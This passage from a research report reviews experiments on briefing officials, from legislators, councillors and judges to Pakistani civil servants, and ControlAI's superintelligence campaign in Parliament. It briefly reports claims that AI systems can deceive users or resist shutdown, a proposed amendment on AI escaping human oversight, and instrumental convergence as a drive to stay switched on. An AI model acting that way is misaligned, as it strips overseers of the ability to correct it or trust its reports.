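Most members of this legislature share office suites, which let Zelizer measure elite cues between officemates. The following year he ran a second round with 81 legislators and 16 new bills, then combined the two rounds. When neither a legislator nor their officemates had been briefed on a bill, the legislator co-sponsored it 10.4% of the time. The table shows how many percentage points each kind of exposure added to that rate.

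| Who had a briefing on the bill | All bills | Bills that died in committee | Bills that reached the floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| The legislator only | 4.5 | 5.2 | 3.4 |
| An officemate only | 3.5 | 0.3 | 8.6 |
| Both | 11.8 | 9.5 | 13.9 |

Briefing a legislator's officemate had nearly 80% as much effect as briefing the legislator. The officemate's briefing mattered only for bills that reached the floor, which fits interviews in which legislators described asking a colleague for advice just before a vote. When both were briefed, the effect was larger than the two separate effects added together. Legislators may grow more confident in a bill after hearing about it twice, or officemates who received the same briefing may discuss it with each other.

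Legislators choose their officemates, and no member of the study shared an office with someone from the other party, so an unbriefed member may have been copying a friend as much as learning from one. Members of Congress seem to behave similarly. According to the Niskanen Center's *Policymakers follow informed expertise*, the political scientist Christian Fong found that when members move to new committees, their allies begin to follow them on the subjects those committees cover. A course that reaches one respected member of each party could influence many others.

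In the second round, Zelizer briefed some legislators himself, and an advocate for a veterans' interest group briefed others. The supplementary materials for *Is Position-Taking Contagious?*, the published version of the work, report that his briefings raised co-sponsorship by 4.4 points and the advocate's by 0.7. Each figure has a margin of error of about seven points, so the experiment cannot show that the caucus was the better messenger, or even that Zelizer's briefings worked in that round alone. The difference would fit with legislators discounting people who have a cause to promote, but it could also be due to chance.

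### Talking across party lines

For his third experiment, Zelizer worked with a bipartisan caucus of first-term legislators. Each member named several bills they were willing to present, and Zelizer drew one at random for discussion at a meeting. Sponsors explained how their bills fitted existing law and what they would cost, and some gave personal reasons. One, whose bill would supply overdose antidotes to emergency workers, said his brother-in-law had died of an overdose.

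Discussion had its largest effect on legislators from the party opposite the bill's sponsor. Those at the meetings co-sponsored 38% of the bills chosen for discussion, compared with 10% of the bills left out. Zelizer argues that legislators hear so little from the other party that they learn something new from a conversation. But the analysis included only nine sponsors and 25 bills, because the other sponsors missed the meetings.

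He then repeated the experiment with a new group and published the combined results in 2022, which showed a much smaller effect. Lee-Whiting, Krashinsky and Roelofs (2023), in *Talking*, reran his analysis on his data and confirmed his figures. Among members of the other party who attended, discussion added about six points to co-sponsorship. Across the whole legislature it added two, which could easily be due to chance. Discussed bills were no more likely to pass or be amended, though there were too few bills to rule out a moderate effect.

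One bill that Zelizer followed separately from the experiment shows how easily pressure from outside the legislature can undo this kind of agreement. A first-term Democrat in the minority wanted to require parents to use booster seats for children up to the age of 12. He presented the bill to the caucus and won a Republican co-sponsor. The Senate passed it unanimously, and two-thirds of the House voted for it, including most Republicans. Before the governor signed it, Tea Party activists attacked it as government interference in parenting, and conservative radio and social media spread the criticism. The legislature recalled the bill and killed it, with two-thirds of the House now opposed. The Republican co-sponsor withdrew his name, and Republicans also took their names off the sponsor's other bills.

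The facts about booster seats had not changed in those weeks. Legislators had learned what the bill would do, but nobody in the caucus had told them who would object. An AI briefing that covers only the technology also leaves out who would object, and a legislator it persuades may face political trouble later.

### Danish councillors and public services

*The Role of Evidence in Politics* (Baekgaard, Christensen and colleagues, 2017) surveyed 954 Danish city councillors, 39% of those then in office. It adapted Kahan's skin-cream experiment to the question of whether public bodies or private companies should provide services such as care for the elderly, which involves party loyalties more than tax letters or veterans' bills do. Councillors saw made-up figures on two suppliers and were asked which had performed better. One answer was always right, but finding it took some arithmetic.

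When the suppliers were called A and B, councillors' politics did not affect their answers. When the labels were "public" and "private", councillors more often misread figures that went against their views. The researchers had hoped that more evidence would overcome this bias, but in a further experiment, supplying more evidence increased it. A sample of ordinary Danes, tested two years later, gave largely similar results.

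Christensen and Moynihan (2020), in *Motivated reasoning and policy information*, tried a different remedy. They told some participants that they would have to justify their evaluations, which earlier studies had found makes people more careful. Both politicians and ordinary citizens then put in more effort. Prior attitudes became somewhat less influential among citizens but more influential among politicians. The researchers suggest that politicians have more reason to stay consistent, since voters and rivals punish them for changing their minds. If so, politicians probably used the extra effort to defend what they already thought.

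Asking each legislator on a course to defend her position in front of the group could make her cling to it. A private exercise, or a question about what would change her mind, seems less risky, though neither study tested that.

The two papers are not independent evidence of bias, since both draw on the survey of councillors from late 2014. The councillors also knew that the figures were invented and that no decision depended on their answers. A councillor choosing a real supplier for her town might have checked the arithmetic or asked a member of staff to do it. Dahlmann and Petersen, in *Politicians reject evidence that conflicts with their beliefs*, expect evidence to affect politicians' attitudes eventually, because few can stay credible while denying clear facts for years, but they did not measure this.

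The Brazilian and Danish results do not necessarily conflict. The Brazilian officials were judging a programme with little party conflict around it, while the Danish councillors were judging one of the oldest disputes in their politics. Hjort and colleagues also gave officials a single number and something to compare it with, such as the gain from an extra year of high school, whereas the Danes had to work out percentages from raw counts. The results of Lindholm and colleagues suggest that simpler figures might have reduced the Danes' bias. To separate the effects of subject and format, a study would have to vary both with the same officials.

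### Helping officials weigh the numbers

Even officials who accept a finding may give it the wrong weight. Eva Vivalt and Aidan Coville studied how policy professionals, mostly in Britain and the United States, revise their beliefs after reading evaluations. According to Hjort and colleagues, the professionals responded more to good news about a programme than to bad news, which would leave them too optimistic. They also paid too little attention to confidence intervals, the ranges that show how uncertain an estimate is.

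The Brazilian officials did not favour good news, but they too gave larger studies too little extra weight. The team showed them a Colombian trial with 1,420 participants and a Jamaican one with 130. If size were the only difference, a careful reader would give the Colombian result about 11 times as much weight, relative to her own earlier guess. The officials gave it 1.8 times as much. When two American studies differed in size by a factor of 38, the officials gave the larger one 5.4 times as much weight.

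A similar error could affect AI policy. A legislator who hears that a model passed a safety test should ask how many times the testers tried to break it. If she treats 20 attempts and 20,000 as nearly the same evidence, she will trust the small test far too much.

In *Understanding and increasing policymakers' sensitivity to program impact*, Mattie Toma and Elizabeth Bell (2024) asked US government officials to value programmes that differed in features such as how many people they helped and for how long. Officials valued programmes with more impact more highly, but by much less than the difference in impact would justify. Two simple aids made their valuations more sensitive to impact. One showed two programmes side by side, and the other converted the total cost into a yearly cost per person helped.

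Suppose two programmes each cost $12 million. One helps 1,000 people for a year and the other helps 2,000 people for three years. An official who sees them on different days may think both are worthwhile and the second is somewhat better. The first costs $12,000 per person per year and the second costs $2,000, so the second provides six times as much help per dollar. If she is given these two figures, she doesn't have to do the arithmetic in her head.

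Neither aid gives officials new facts about the programmes, so some of their apparent ignorance may come from how information is presented. A briefing on AI could show two versions of a testing requirement side by side, with the cost of each and the number of models it would cover. That might improve decisions more than another hour on how the models work. But Toma and Bell measured how officials valued programmes in an experiment, and a better valuation could still be overridden in budget negotiations.

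### Do officials respond like everyone else?

Most of the evidence on climate and vaccines came from members of the public, who are much easier to recruit than officials such as mayors. In *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior*, Joshua Kertzer (2022) examined how far such results apply to people in power by pooling 162 treatments that researchers had tried on both political elites and ordinary citizens. He concluded that political scientists overstate how differently the two groups make decisions. Where their attitudes differed, much of the gap arose because people who become elites differ from the public in traits such as education, rather than because they have special expertise.

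The Danish table experiments fit this pattern, since councillors and citizens made largely similar mistakes. The finding that having to justify an answer helps citizens but hurts politicians is an exception, and it suggests where to expect others. Politicians seem to read a message much as other people do until someone asks them to justify their answer, when their job starts to influence it. Kertzer's average could easily hide an exception of this kind.

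It therefore seems reasonable to apply findings from the public to politicians and officials when the question is whether a message is clear or believable. If a consensus message or a particular speaker fails with the public, there is little reason to expect better results with legislators. Public studies are a poorer guide to the last two of the five steps. Paired experiments mostly compare answers to survey questions, and ordinary citizens have no equivalent of a committee vote that their party leader is watching.

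### When information led to an official act

Both the Brazilian mayors and the briefed legislators could act alone, by ordering letters or signing a bill. Their lessons covered a specific action open to them, and the mayors saw a sample letter. A nonpartisan association or a bipartisan caucus organised the lessons. Nobody was campaigning against the action, which may matter most, given what happened to the booster seats.

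This list is a reasonable guess from a few studies that differ in many other ways, since no experiment varied these conditions one at a time. Researchers who set out to measure official acts also tended to choose easy subjects. Hjort's team wanted a policy that was cheap and within a mayor's control. Zelizer kept to bipartisan issues, partly for the ethical reason that he did not want his research to change contested laws. The Danish researchers studied a divisive subject but measured only how politicians read a table. These experiments therefore cannot show whether technical information changes votes when the parties disagree. Researchers have moved votes on disputed bills by telling legislators what their constituents think, but that is political information, and it works through legislators' wish to be re-elected.

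A bill to license frontier AI models meets few of the conditions. No legislator can pass it alone, since it needs a majority in two chambers and a president's signature, and companies lobby over it. A short briefing may still persuade a legislator to co-sponsor it, particularly if she already leans toward it. Smaller decisions on AI are more like the tax letters. A state agency's director can require staff to record every failure of the AI systems they use, and a mayor can ask a supplier for test results before buying an AI system. An hour's teaching seems more likely to lead to decisions like these, provided the teacher brings a draft of the order.

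## Long courses, and whose ideas they carry

The Brazilian mayors learned one useful thing about tax letters in 45 minutes. In a course that runs for weeks, a teacher can try to change how officials think, including about decisions the teacher never mentions. Economists have tested this on American judges and Pakistani civil servants, in two studies that Daniel Chen of the Toulouse School of Economics worked on. Both groups seem to have moved in the direction their teachers favoured.

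Judges are a good group for studying this question. A US federal judge holds office for life, answers to no party leader and has to decide the cases in front of her. If a course changes what she thinks the law should do, little prevents her from acting on that view in her rulings.

### Two weeks by the beach

In 1976 Henry Manne began running a two-week economics course for federal judges from a centre at the University of Miami. Manne was a leader of the law and economics movement, which wanted courts to weigh the costs and benefits of legal rules. One of its ideas was that penalties should be high enough to deter offences, given the chance of being caught. If a firm saves $1 million by dumping waste illegally, and inspectors catch one such firm in ten, a $1 million fine costs the firm only $100,000 on average, so dumping is still profitable. To deter it, the fine would have to exceed $10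 million. Before economists took up the subject, lawyers had mostly justified punishment as retribution or as a way to reform the offender.

Ash, Chen and Naidu (2024), in *Ideas Have Consequences*, matched the course's attendance lists to about 200,000 appeal cases and a million criminal sentences. The course ran once or twice a year until 1998, and by 1990 four in ten federal judges had taken it. The centre paid for a beachside hotel and invited the judges' families, but the work was demanding. Ruth Bader Ginsburg, a Supreme Court justice appointed by a Democrat, wrote that the teaching was "far more intense than the Florida sun".

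Much of the money came from corporations and pro-business foundations. Manne recalled asking eleven large corporations for $10,000 each and receiving it from all of them. His letters focused on antitrust, the law against monopolies and price-fixing. He opened the course to every federal judge and admitted them in the order they applied, partly because he feared being accused of recruiting judges his donors had chosen.

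### Separating the course from the judges who chose it

Judges who signed up for the economics course may already have been turning against regulation. Ash and his co-authors found that judges who never attended had ruled differently from attendees even before the course, and that their rulings were changing at a different pace. They therefore left those judges out of the main comparison and compared attendees with colleagues who took the same course in other years.

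Suppose, with invented numbers, that Judges Hall and Reed sit on the same appeal court. Hall takes the course in 1980 and Reed in 1984. Between the late 1970s and 1982, the share of Hall's votes that go against federal agencies rises from 40% to 55%, while Reed's rises from 42% to 44%. Reed's two-point rise estimates how much Hall's share would have risen without the course, which leaves an estimated effect of 13 points. Courts assign cases to judges more or less at random, so Hall was probably not just hearing weaker cases from the agencies.

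This works only if the year a judge attended was unrelated to any change in her views. From 1977 until the late 1980s, more judges applied than the course could take, and the centre moved late applicants to a later session. Judges appointed by Republicans were a little more likely to attend at some point, but the appointing party did not predict the year they attended. Older judges tended to go earlier.

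Because everyone in the comparison eventually takes the course, the method can measure its effects only for the first few years after attendance. It also doesn't measure the effect on judges who never wanted to go, so the results may not apply to reluctant legislators who are pressed to attend an AI course.

### How rulings and sentences changed

| What the judges did | Change after the course | Main reason for doubt |
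|---|---|---|
| Used economic language in appeal opinions | Up by about 0.3 standard deviations | Fades in the long run |
| Voted against labour and environmental agencies | Up by about 16 percentage points | The trend may have begun before the course |
| Voted conservatively in economic cases | Up by 5 to 30 points, depending on the method | Researchers had coded only 5% of cases |
| Voted conservatively in other cases | No clear change | Same small sample |
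| Ruled against antitrust claims | No clear change | About 100 cases |
| Sent convicted defendants to prison | Up by about 6 points | An earlier trend remains possible |

The vote against agencies is the clearest governance choice in the table. Judges were already voting against these agencies more often in the three years before they attended, so some may have signed up because their views were shifting. When the researchers allow for each judge's drift over time, the earlier trend disappears and the jump after the course remains. But the result disappears if every case counts equally, instead of every year a judge served. Ash and colleagues count judges' years equally to keep the busiest courts from dominating, but the finding would be stronger if it held under both methods.

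The sentencing result holds after that change, and also when the comparison includes judges who never attended. It is also odd because the course hardly covered criminal law. The judges may have applied the idea of deterrence there themselves, which is the kind of transfer a long course is meant to produce. The share of defendants sent to prison rose by eight percentage points for crimes other than drug offences and by four for drug offences, and the smaller rise could be chance. Milton Friedman, the best-known free-market economist among the lecturers, liked to open with the case for legalising recreational drugs, and the researchers think his view influenced the judges, though the difference between the two rises may also be chance.

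Their claims have shrunk over the years. An early draft, Ash, Chen and Naidu (2017), reported that judges who sat with trained colleagues also picked up economic language, much as Zelizer's legislators learned from officemates. The later version finds little sign of this. Ash, Chen and Naidu (2022) still reported laxer antitrust enforcement, but the abstract of Ash, Chen and Naidu (2026), published in *The Quarterly Journal of Economics*, omits that claim. The evidence that Manne's donors got what they paid for is therefore weakest on antitrust, the subject he had stressed to them.

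### Accurate lessons, slanted course

Manne invited liberal economists as well as conservative ones. A former director of the course said that Paul Samuelson, a liberal, usually lectured on personal investment, and that Orley Ashenfelter explained how to predict the price of wine from the weather, followed by a tasting. George Priest, who taught there regularly, thought Manne had kept the liberals to safe subjects. "A liberal economist teaching supply and demand is hardly dangerous", he wrote.

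Ash and colleagues say the course taught only mainstream economics, and they think this is why it persuaded people. In their view, judges would have seen through a sales pitch but trusted economists with academic reputations to protect. So every lesson could be accurate even if the choice of lessons favored one side. An AI course with equal numbers of worried and unworried researchers might still be heavily slanted if one group taught whether AI could escape human control and the other taught how to write a good prompt.

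The judges may also have ruled better afterwards. Ash and colleagues cite a study by Baye and Wright, who found that losing parties appealed fewer antitrust decisions by judges with economics training. But later judges were no more likely to cite the opinions of Manne's graduates, and the graduates used no more statistical language than before, and perhaps less. They seem to have learned the concepts of economics without the habit of checking claims against data.

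After the two weeks, the centre also mailed graduates further material and invited them to more events. Those appointed by Republicans became more likely to join the Federalist Society, a conservative legal network. The measured effect of attendance includes these later influences, and nobody can say how much of it came from the teaching itself.

Ash and colleagues roughly estimate the courses' effect on the country as a whole. They multiply their smallest estimate, a five-point rise in conservative votes on economic cases, by the 40% of appeal judges who attended. The result is two points, a tenth of the 20-point rise in conservative voting between the mid-1970s and the early 2000s. This calculation assumes that the effect lasted, which their main method cannot show.

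Courses can also make students more sceptical of free markets. Ash and colleagues cite Cantoni and his co-authors, who found that a new school curriculum in China did this, as the government had intended.

### A lottery between two books

Unlike the Manne study, the Pakistani trial used random assignment. Mehmood, Naseer and Chen (2021), in *Training Policymakers in Econometrics*, worked with the academy that trains the country's elite civil servants. The participants were about 200 new recruits, although the paper calls them deputy ministers and the World Bank's *What happens when you train senior civil servants in econometrics?* describes them as well into their careers. The service picks about that many recruits each year from some 15,000 people who sit its entrance exam.

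The recruits first chose between two books. *Mastering 'Metrics* is an introduction to causal inference, or working out whether one thing causes another, and it covers selection bias. *Mindsight* is a self-help book. A lottery then decided which book each recruit got. Those who asked for the statistics book had a 60% chance of receiving it, and those who asked for the self-help book had an 85% chance of receiving that. The analysis adjusts for these choices, so a prior taste for statistics should not explain the results.

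Each recruit wrote two graded essays of about 1,500 words, one summarising the book and one applying it to the job. In March 2021, four months after the academy assigned the books, each group met online for a talk by the prize-winning essayists, a video lecture by one of the book's authors and a discussion. The academy normally forbids outsiders to randomise its training, but the pandemic had sent the recruits home, where the rules for on-site teaching did not apply.

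In May the researchers asked all the recruits to choose between two projects for the schools of Kuchlak, a small city in Balochistan. One would install computer labs and the other would give children deworming treatment. The instructions recommended the labs, "given IT is the future", so that anyone trying to please the researchers would choose them. The recruits then read a few lines about a randomised study, which found that deworming raised hourly earnings by 13% up to 20 years later, and chose again. Among those who had studied causal inference, the share choosing deworming rose from 40% to 80%. The study did not change the choices of those who had read the self-help book.

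If that is right, a trial of briefings alone would have missed it, since the same short message worked only on people who had taken the longer course. But the Brazilian officials moved a third of the way towards a study's finding with no training. Perhaps Brazilian mayors had more experience of weighing up programmes than first-year recruits, or perhaps the Pakistani comparison group was too small to show a modest response.

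### What the recruits did and what they said

| Outcome | Result for the trained group | What kind of evidence it is |
|---|---|---|
| Importance of quantitative evidence, from 1 to 5 | Up by 0.9 before the March session and 1.5 after it | Stated opinion |
| Exams in research methods and public policy | Up by 0.5 to 0.8 standard deviations | Real exams, which measure learning |
| Public money they would spend on a randomised trial | Up by 300% | Stated amount |
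| Public money they would spend on correlational data | Down by 50% | Stated amount |
| Choice of deworming | From 40% to 80% | Stated choice, copied from a real decision |
| Visiting an orphanage or volunteering at a poor school | No change | Real behaviour, but not a governance choice |

None of these is a governance choice. Officials of similar rank were deciding between deworming and computer labs at the time, but the recruits' answers did not bind anyone in Kuchlak. The exam results are the most convincing, because the academy set the exams for its own purposes, although the research methods exam covered some of the same material as the book. The recruits' teamwork scores did not change, nor did the value they placed on qualitative evidence or on advice from senior officials.

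The effects are suspiciously large. Attitudes shifted by a standard deviation or more, far more than most of the studies of climate and vaccine messages found, and the doubling on the deworming question is larger still. Measurement probably explains some of this. The abstract presents a 50% rise in the importance attached to quantitative evidence as a six-month result, but the recruits gave those answers at the end of the March session, straight after the lecture and discussion. The 0.9-point rise recorded before that session is a better guide to what lasted. One survey question offered the answer that randomised trials compare "apples to apples", a phrase that also appears in the trained recruits' essays, so some may have been repeating a slogan.

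Mehmood and colleagues answer part of this. Besides the nudge towards computer labs, they point out that only recruits who had expected deworming to raise earnings by less than 13% switched to it, which is what people would do if they were responding to the 13% figure and is harder to explain as politeness. They write in one place that there was essentially no attrition and in another that about a tenth of the recruits dropped out, though evenly across the two groups.

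The deworming question also assumes that the switch was an improvement. The recruits saw one favourable study of one project and nothing about the other. A good student of causal inference might have asked whether worms are as common in Kuchlak as where the study was done, or what trials of computer labs had found. The course taught recruits to trust a certain kind of evidence, as Manne's had taught judges to think in terms of costs and incentives. Randomised trials deserve a good deal of trust, so this may be worth teaching, but it is still a school of thought, and two of its leading members wrote the book.

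The researchers did plan to look at official acts. In the trial's registry entry, Chen, Mehmood and Naseer (2022) name the recruits' budget requests to the Finance Ministry as the policy outcome. They expected more requests for deworming and no change in requests for repairing schools and orphanages. The entry also describes a second trial, on 300 tax officers, that would count the reminder letters they sent and the tax they collected. These would be good tests, but the researchers registered them in December 2022, more than a year after the training had ended, so the plan gives little protection against choosing outcomes after seeing the data. The entry reports no results. Shaheen Naseer lists the paper on her website as submitted to a journal.

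### Teaching AI's benefits, and its harms

The same three researchers have run a trial of AI teaching for officials, which comes closest to this report's question. Chen, Mehmood and Naseer (2021), in *Training Policymakers in AI*, planned to divide 300 Pakistani officials at random into three groups. One would attend a workshop on what AI could do for policymaking, another would attend one on its dangers, and the third would get no training. The outcomes would include policy decisions, measured using government records.

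*AI Education as State Capacity* (Mehmood, Naseer and Chen, 2024) reported that officials who attended the AI workshops became more willing to adopt AI and put more money into digitisation. Exposure to what the researchers call AI fairness activism lowered both. On a digital platform where citizens rate civil servants, ratings rose for officials with the AI training, particularly over land disputes, and fell for those exposed to the activism. Naseer's website lists what seems to be the same project under a title that refers to "unintended consequences", presumably meaning that teaching officials about fairness left citizens less satisfied.

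Funding decisions are official acts, so this is better evidence than the deworming exercise. It also shows that a change in behaviour reveals little about understanding, since both groups learned something about AI, but one spent more on it and the other spent less. The ratings may mean that the enthusiasts served the public better. But people who rate officials online probably like digital services more than most, and a citizen harmed by an unfair system may never learn that it was unfair. The reported design also differs from the registered one. The researchers assigned the two kinds of teaching independently, so some officials received both.

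### Courses on using AI

Most AI training for officials teaches them to use the tools, and the best recent trial tested that kind of training. In *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) randomised 1,559 Pakistani trial judges into three groups. The first received JudgeGPT, an AI assistant that draws on Pakistani law, and training in how to use it. The second received JudgeGPT and a general course on technology and law, and the third received only the general course.

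Judges with the specific training used the assistant four times as much as those with the general course. They asked it more often to improve or summarise text and less often to answer open-ended legal questions, where its mistakes are harder to catch. In a district with a typical number of these judges, courts resolved 6.3% more cases a year. Appeals fell slightly, and the judges did not report heavier workloads. The team found little change in how the judges wrote about women or Muslims.

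The trial measured how many cases the judges resolved and how well they wrote, but not whether they decided cases differently. Everyone in the trial took a course, so it cannot show what the general course achieved on its own. Still, the specific training steered judges away from the uses where the tool is least reliable, a small example of officials learning how AI fails and changing what they do.

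*The Main Barrier to AI Adoption in the Public Sector* (2026) describes a 20-hour course for public servants in Brazil's Federal District, with four hours on limitations, risks and ethics. It too reports on productivity, in two government cases, but not on how officials chose to govern AI.

Governments are already expanding this kind of teaching. Pakistan hopes to train more than a million civil servants in AI by 2028, according to the United Nations University's *From Pakistan to the World* (2026). In August 2026 the country's technology ministry launched a leadership programme for senior officials with Alibaba Cloud (MEA Tech Watch, *Pakistan launches AI leadership programme for public sector with Alibaba Cloud*, 2026). The programme covers governance as well as practical applications, but its stated aim is to speed up AI adoption, and Alibaba sells AI. The earlier Pakistani trial suggests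 that officials will leave the programme more willing to spend money on AI, even if everything they hear is true.

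## What AI briefings have changed so far

The Pakistani officials who attended AI workshops were deciding how much to spend on the technology. Legislators who might license or ban AI systems have received many AI briefings, but researchers have seldom tested their effects. The strongest trial measured whether legislators opened a link or joined a webinar. The most ambitious campaign extended to amendments and bills but had no comparison group.

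### An email to every state legislator

In late 2021 Schiff and Schiff, who run an AI governance lab at Purdue University, worked with a non-partisan AI think tank to email more than 7,300 US state legislative offices. Each office received one of six versions, chosen at random, of an email inviting the legislator to a webinar that December. Some versions told a story, such as the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams because of facial recognition software. Others offered expert information with a fact sheet, and the control versions only described the think tank. Each of the three approaches had one version about technological competition and another about ethics.

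*Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting* measured engagement by clicks on the story or fact sheet and by registration for or attendance at the webinar. Compared with the control email, expert information raised engagement by 28% and stories raised it by 34%, and the paper treats the two approaches as equally effective. These are relative increases. If 5 in 100 offices had responded to the control email (an invented figure), 6 or 7 in 100 would have responded to the others.

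Legislators were as interested in ethics as in competition, regardless of party. Offices in states that had not yet passed a law on AI responded more, which is encouraging for anyone hoping to reach beginners. But offices in legislatures with more staff and longer sessions also responded more, while part-time legislatures, which have the fewest people to research a bill, were harder to reach.

The trial covers only the first of the five steps, attention. Some of the clicks may have come from aides, and nobody checked what the readers learned or how the legislators later voted. The trial also took place in 2021, a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Such an email might then have been the first thing a legislator had read about AI policy, but today it would compete with dozens of others. The comparison between stories and facts probably applies better today than the response rates do, because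 a crowded inbox affects both kinds of email.

### ControlAI's briefings in Westminster

ControlAI is a non-profit that campaigns to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Its staff meet legislators, usually one at a time, explain why they think superintelligence could cause human extinction, and ask each legislator to sign a statement. The British version cites Nobel laureates, scientists and heads of AI companies who have called the risk of extinction a global priority. Its signatories state that superintelligent systems would compromise national and global security, and ask the government to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful AI.

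In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez, who heads the British programme, describes how it grew. The team began with no contacts in Parliament. Several MPs and staff members said that nobody would sign a statement containing the word "extinction", and the first ten supporters were hard to find. After 40 or 50 had signed, supporters began introducing colleagues to the team, and meetings became easier to arrange. This fits Zelizer's finding that legislators follow colleagues who have been briefed.

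By 5 May 2026 ControlAI had held more than 160 meetings and collected 125 signatures, 93 from the UK Parliament and 32 from the legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. These figures come from an assessment of the campaign by lgonza and a co-author on the Effective Altruism Forum. About 48.5% of the politicians who had not yet supported the campaign when they met ControlAI later signed. In January 2026 members of the House of Lords raised superintelligence in two debates, one of them about an international moratorium.

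The briefings probably gave legislators some useful technical understanding, although nobody tested them on it. García Martínez recalls that they were very surprised to hear that AI systems can deceive their users or resist being shut down without any engineer having programmed them to. But ControlAI also teaches that developers cannot build superintelligence safely, which many experts dispute. A signature may show that a legislator understood the argument, trusted the Nobel laureates, or was happy to remind ministers of a promise.

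### What "one in two" leaves out

The 48.5% conversion rate covers only people who accepted a meeting. ControlAI started by contacting all UK lawmakers, according to Andrea (2026), who published the organisation's results. About 1,700 people sit in the two Houses and the three devolved legislatures. If each of the 160 meetings was with a different politician who had not yet signed, roughly a tenth of those contacted accepted a meeting and about 78, or less than 5%, signed.

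On the same assumption, the other 47 or so signed without a meeting or before one began. lgonza estimates that five to ten of them signed because of emails from constituents. Others had presumably heard about the campaign from colleagues. So some of the 78 might have signed without a briefing if ControlAI had just sent them the text.

Nobody can say how many signatures the briefings produced, because there is no comparison group. For the same reason, the 48.5% figure doesn't measure the effect of either the invitation or attendance. Politicians who accept a meeting about extinction are probably more open to the idea than those who ignore the email. The news was also changing. García Martínez thinks that sexualised deepfakes and the visible speed of AI progress helped persuade legislators, and both would have influenced politicians who never met ControlAI. The briefings probably did produce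 some signatures, since many attendees had never heard of the subject.

The evaluators were not independent either, since both belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that works with ControlAI and that some ControlAI staff helped to found. They declared these ties, let ControlAI comment on a draft, and published their method so that others could criticise it. They concluded that more funding for the campaign would be among the most cost-effective ways to reduce the risk of extinction from AI.

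They based this partly on a comparison with eight other British campaigns that ranked ControlAI at or near the top for speed. That ranking depends on counting peers and members of the devolved legislatures. The table uses their figures for MPs only. MPs are harder to win over because they have to face voters. García Martínez dates the first briefings to September 2024, three months earlier than the evaluators do, so the table gives a range for ControlAI.

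| Campaign | What MPs supported | MPs | Time taken | MPs per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | Statement on extinction risk and binding AI rules | About 46 | 16–20 months | 28–35 |
| Zero Hour | Climate and Nature Bill | 192 | About 5½ years | 35 |
| People's Pledge | Referendum on membership of the European Union | 87 | About a year | 87 |
| Friends of the Earth's Big Ask | Parliamentary motion linked to a new climate law | 412 | 3½ years | 118 |

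On this measure ControlAI was about as fast as Zero Hour and much slower than the other two, but its subject was far less familiar. Many MPs already had firm opinions on Europe and most accepted that climate change was a problem, whereas only one sitting legislator anywhere, the US congressman Ted Lieu, had signed a statement on extinction from AI when ControlAI began. Forty-six MPs is a lot for about three staff working on such an unfamiliar subject. But Friends of the Earth, which ran the campaign that changed the law, also persuaded about 200,000 people to write to their MPs.

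### The amendment on shutting down data centres

Halfway through one briefing, a parliamentarian interrupted García Martínez to ask what to do about the problem, adding, "I can go home very aware and still not know what to do." ControlAI then began suggesting next steps earlier in the conversation. One supporter, the Labour MP Alex Sobel, took up a suggestion to amend the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. He drafted the amendment, NC12, with input from ControlAI and tabled it in March 2026.

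*Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (UK Parliament, 2026) would have allowed the government to take "last-resort powers" to shut down a data centre, or the AI systems running in it, if AI had helped to cause a security failure that threatened catastrophe. Data centre operators would have had to install shutdown equipment and regularly rehearse using it. A minister who used the powers would have had to report to Parliament within seven days. The government would also have had to report every six months on possible causes of such emergencies, including AI that could escape human oversight.

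The rehearsals are sensible, since an order to shut down is of little use if the operator has never tried it. Eleven MPs joined Sobel in sponsoring the amendment: seven from Labour, two Conservatives, one from Plaid Cymru and one independent. Sponsorship is an official act, so briefings may have led these twelve MPs to act, although ControlAI had not necessarily briefed them all.

MPs never voted on NC12. They debated it with the other proposed changes on 16 June, as the debate in Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) records. MPs rejected the three other proposals they voted on, according to Valerie Vaz MP's summary of the bill's remaining stages (2026), and passed the bill without a division. In the Lords, Baroness Kidron and Lord Clement-Jones then proposed a change to test whether one of the bill's main definitions covered generative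 AI models, as UK Parliament's list of Lords amendments shows.

This seems to have happened because the politicians briefed lacked power, not because the briefings failed to inform them. Twelve informed MPs can put an idea on the order paper, but a government with a majority decides which amendments get into its bills. ControlAI mostly met backbenchers and peers, while ministers held at least 530 meetings with the AI industry and its allies.

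On 8 September Sobel tried again, introducing his own Artificial Superintelligence Bill, which would ban the development and use of superintelligent systems. Three days later more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support it and to seek an international agreement during Britain's presidency of the G20. The government said the bill was not the right approach, as Stan (2026) reported in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*. Parliament set the bill's second reading for 13 November, but backbench bills of this kind seldom become law unless the government makes time for them.

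The letter asked for much more than the original statement. By May, 93 members of the two Houses had called for binding regulation, and by September more than 70 were calling for a ban, though they may not be the same people. Still, the later support is some evidence against the suspicion that politicians signed the first statement only because it committed them to so little.

### Canada and the United States

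ControlAI has used the same approach in Canada, where one staff member met about 100 lawmakers in roughly nine months. The Canadian Parliament then held a series of hearings on AI risk and superintelligence, which Andrea credits to ControlAI's work. Two people from ControlAI gave evidence, as did staff from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Future of Life Institute, two American non-profits that also warn about extinction.

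Calling witnesses is an official committee act, so the hearings are a real result if the briefings caused them. An advocate who teaches legislators may also influence whom they hear from next. The lawmakers may then learn a great deal from the hearings but meet few people who would dispute what they were told at the first briefing.

In the United States, slightly more than one full-time-equivalent employee briefed 18 members of Congress and staff in more than 90 offices over about nine months. The effect of these briefings is harder to determine. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence in September 2026 (ABC News, *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI*). The bill followed the briefings but may have had nothing to do with them.

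### Experts who already know the arguments

ControlAI's strategy assumes that most decision-makers don't take the risk seriously because they haven't heard about it. One way to check this is to see whether people who know more about AI safety are more worried. Severin Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* and found that the least concerned were also the least familiar with AI safety concepts. Of the experts surveyed, 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate goals, such as staying switched on, because these help with almost any goal.

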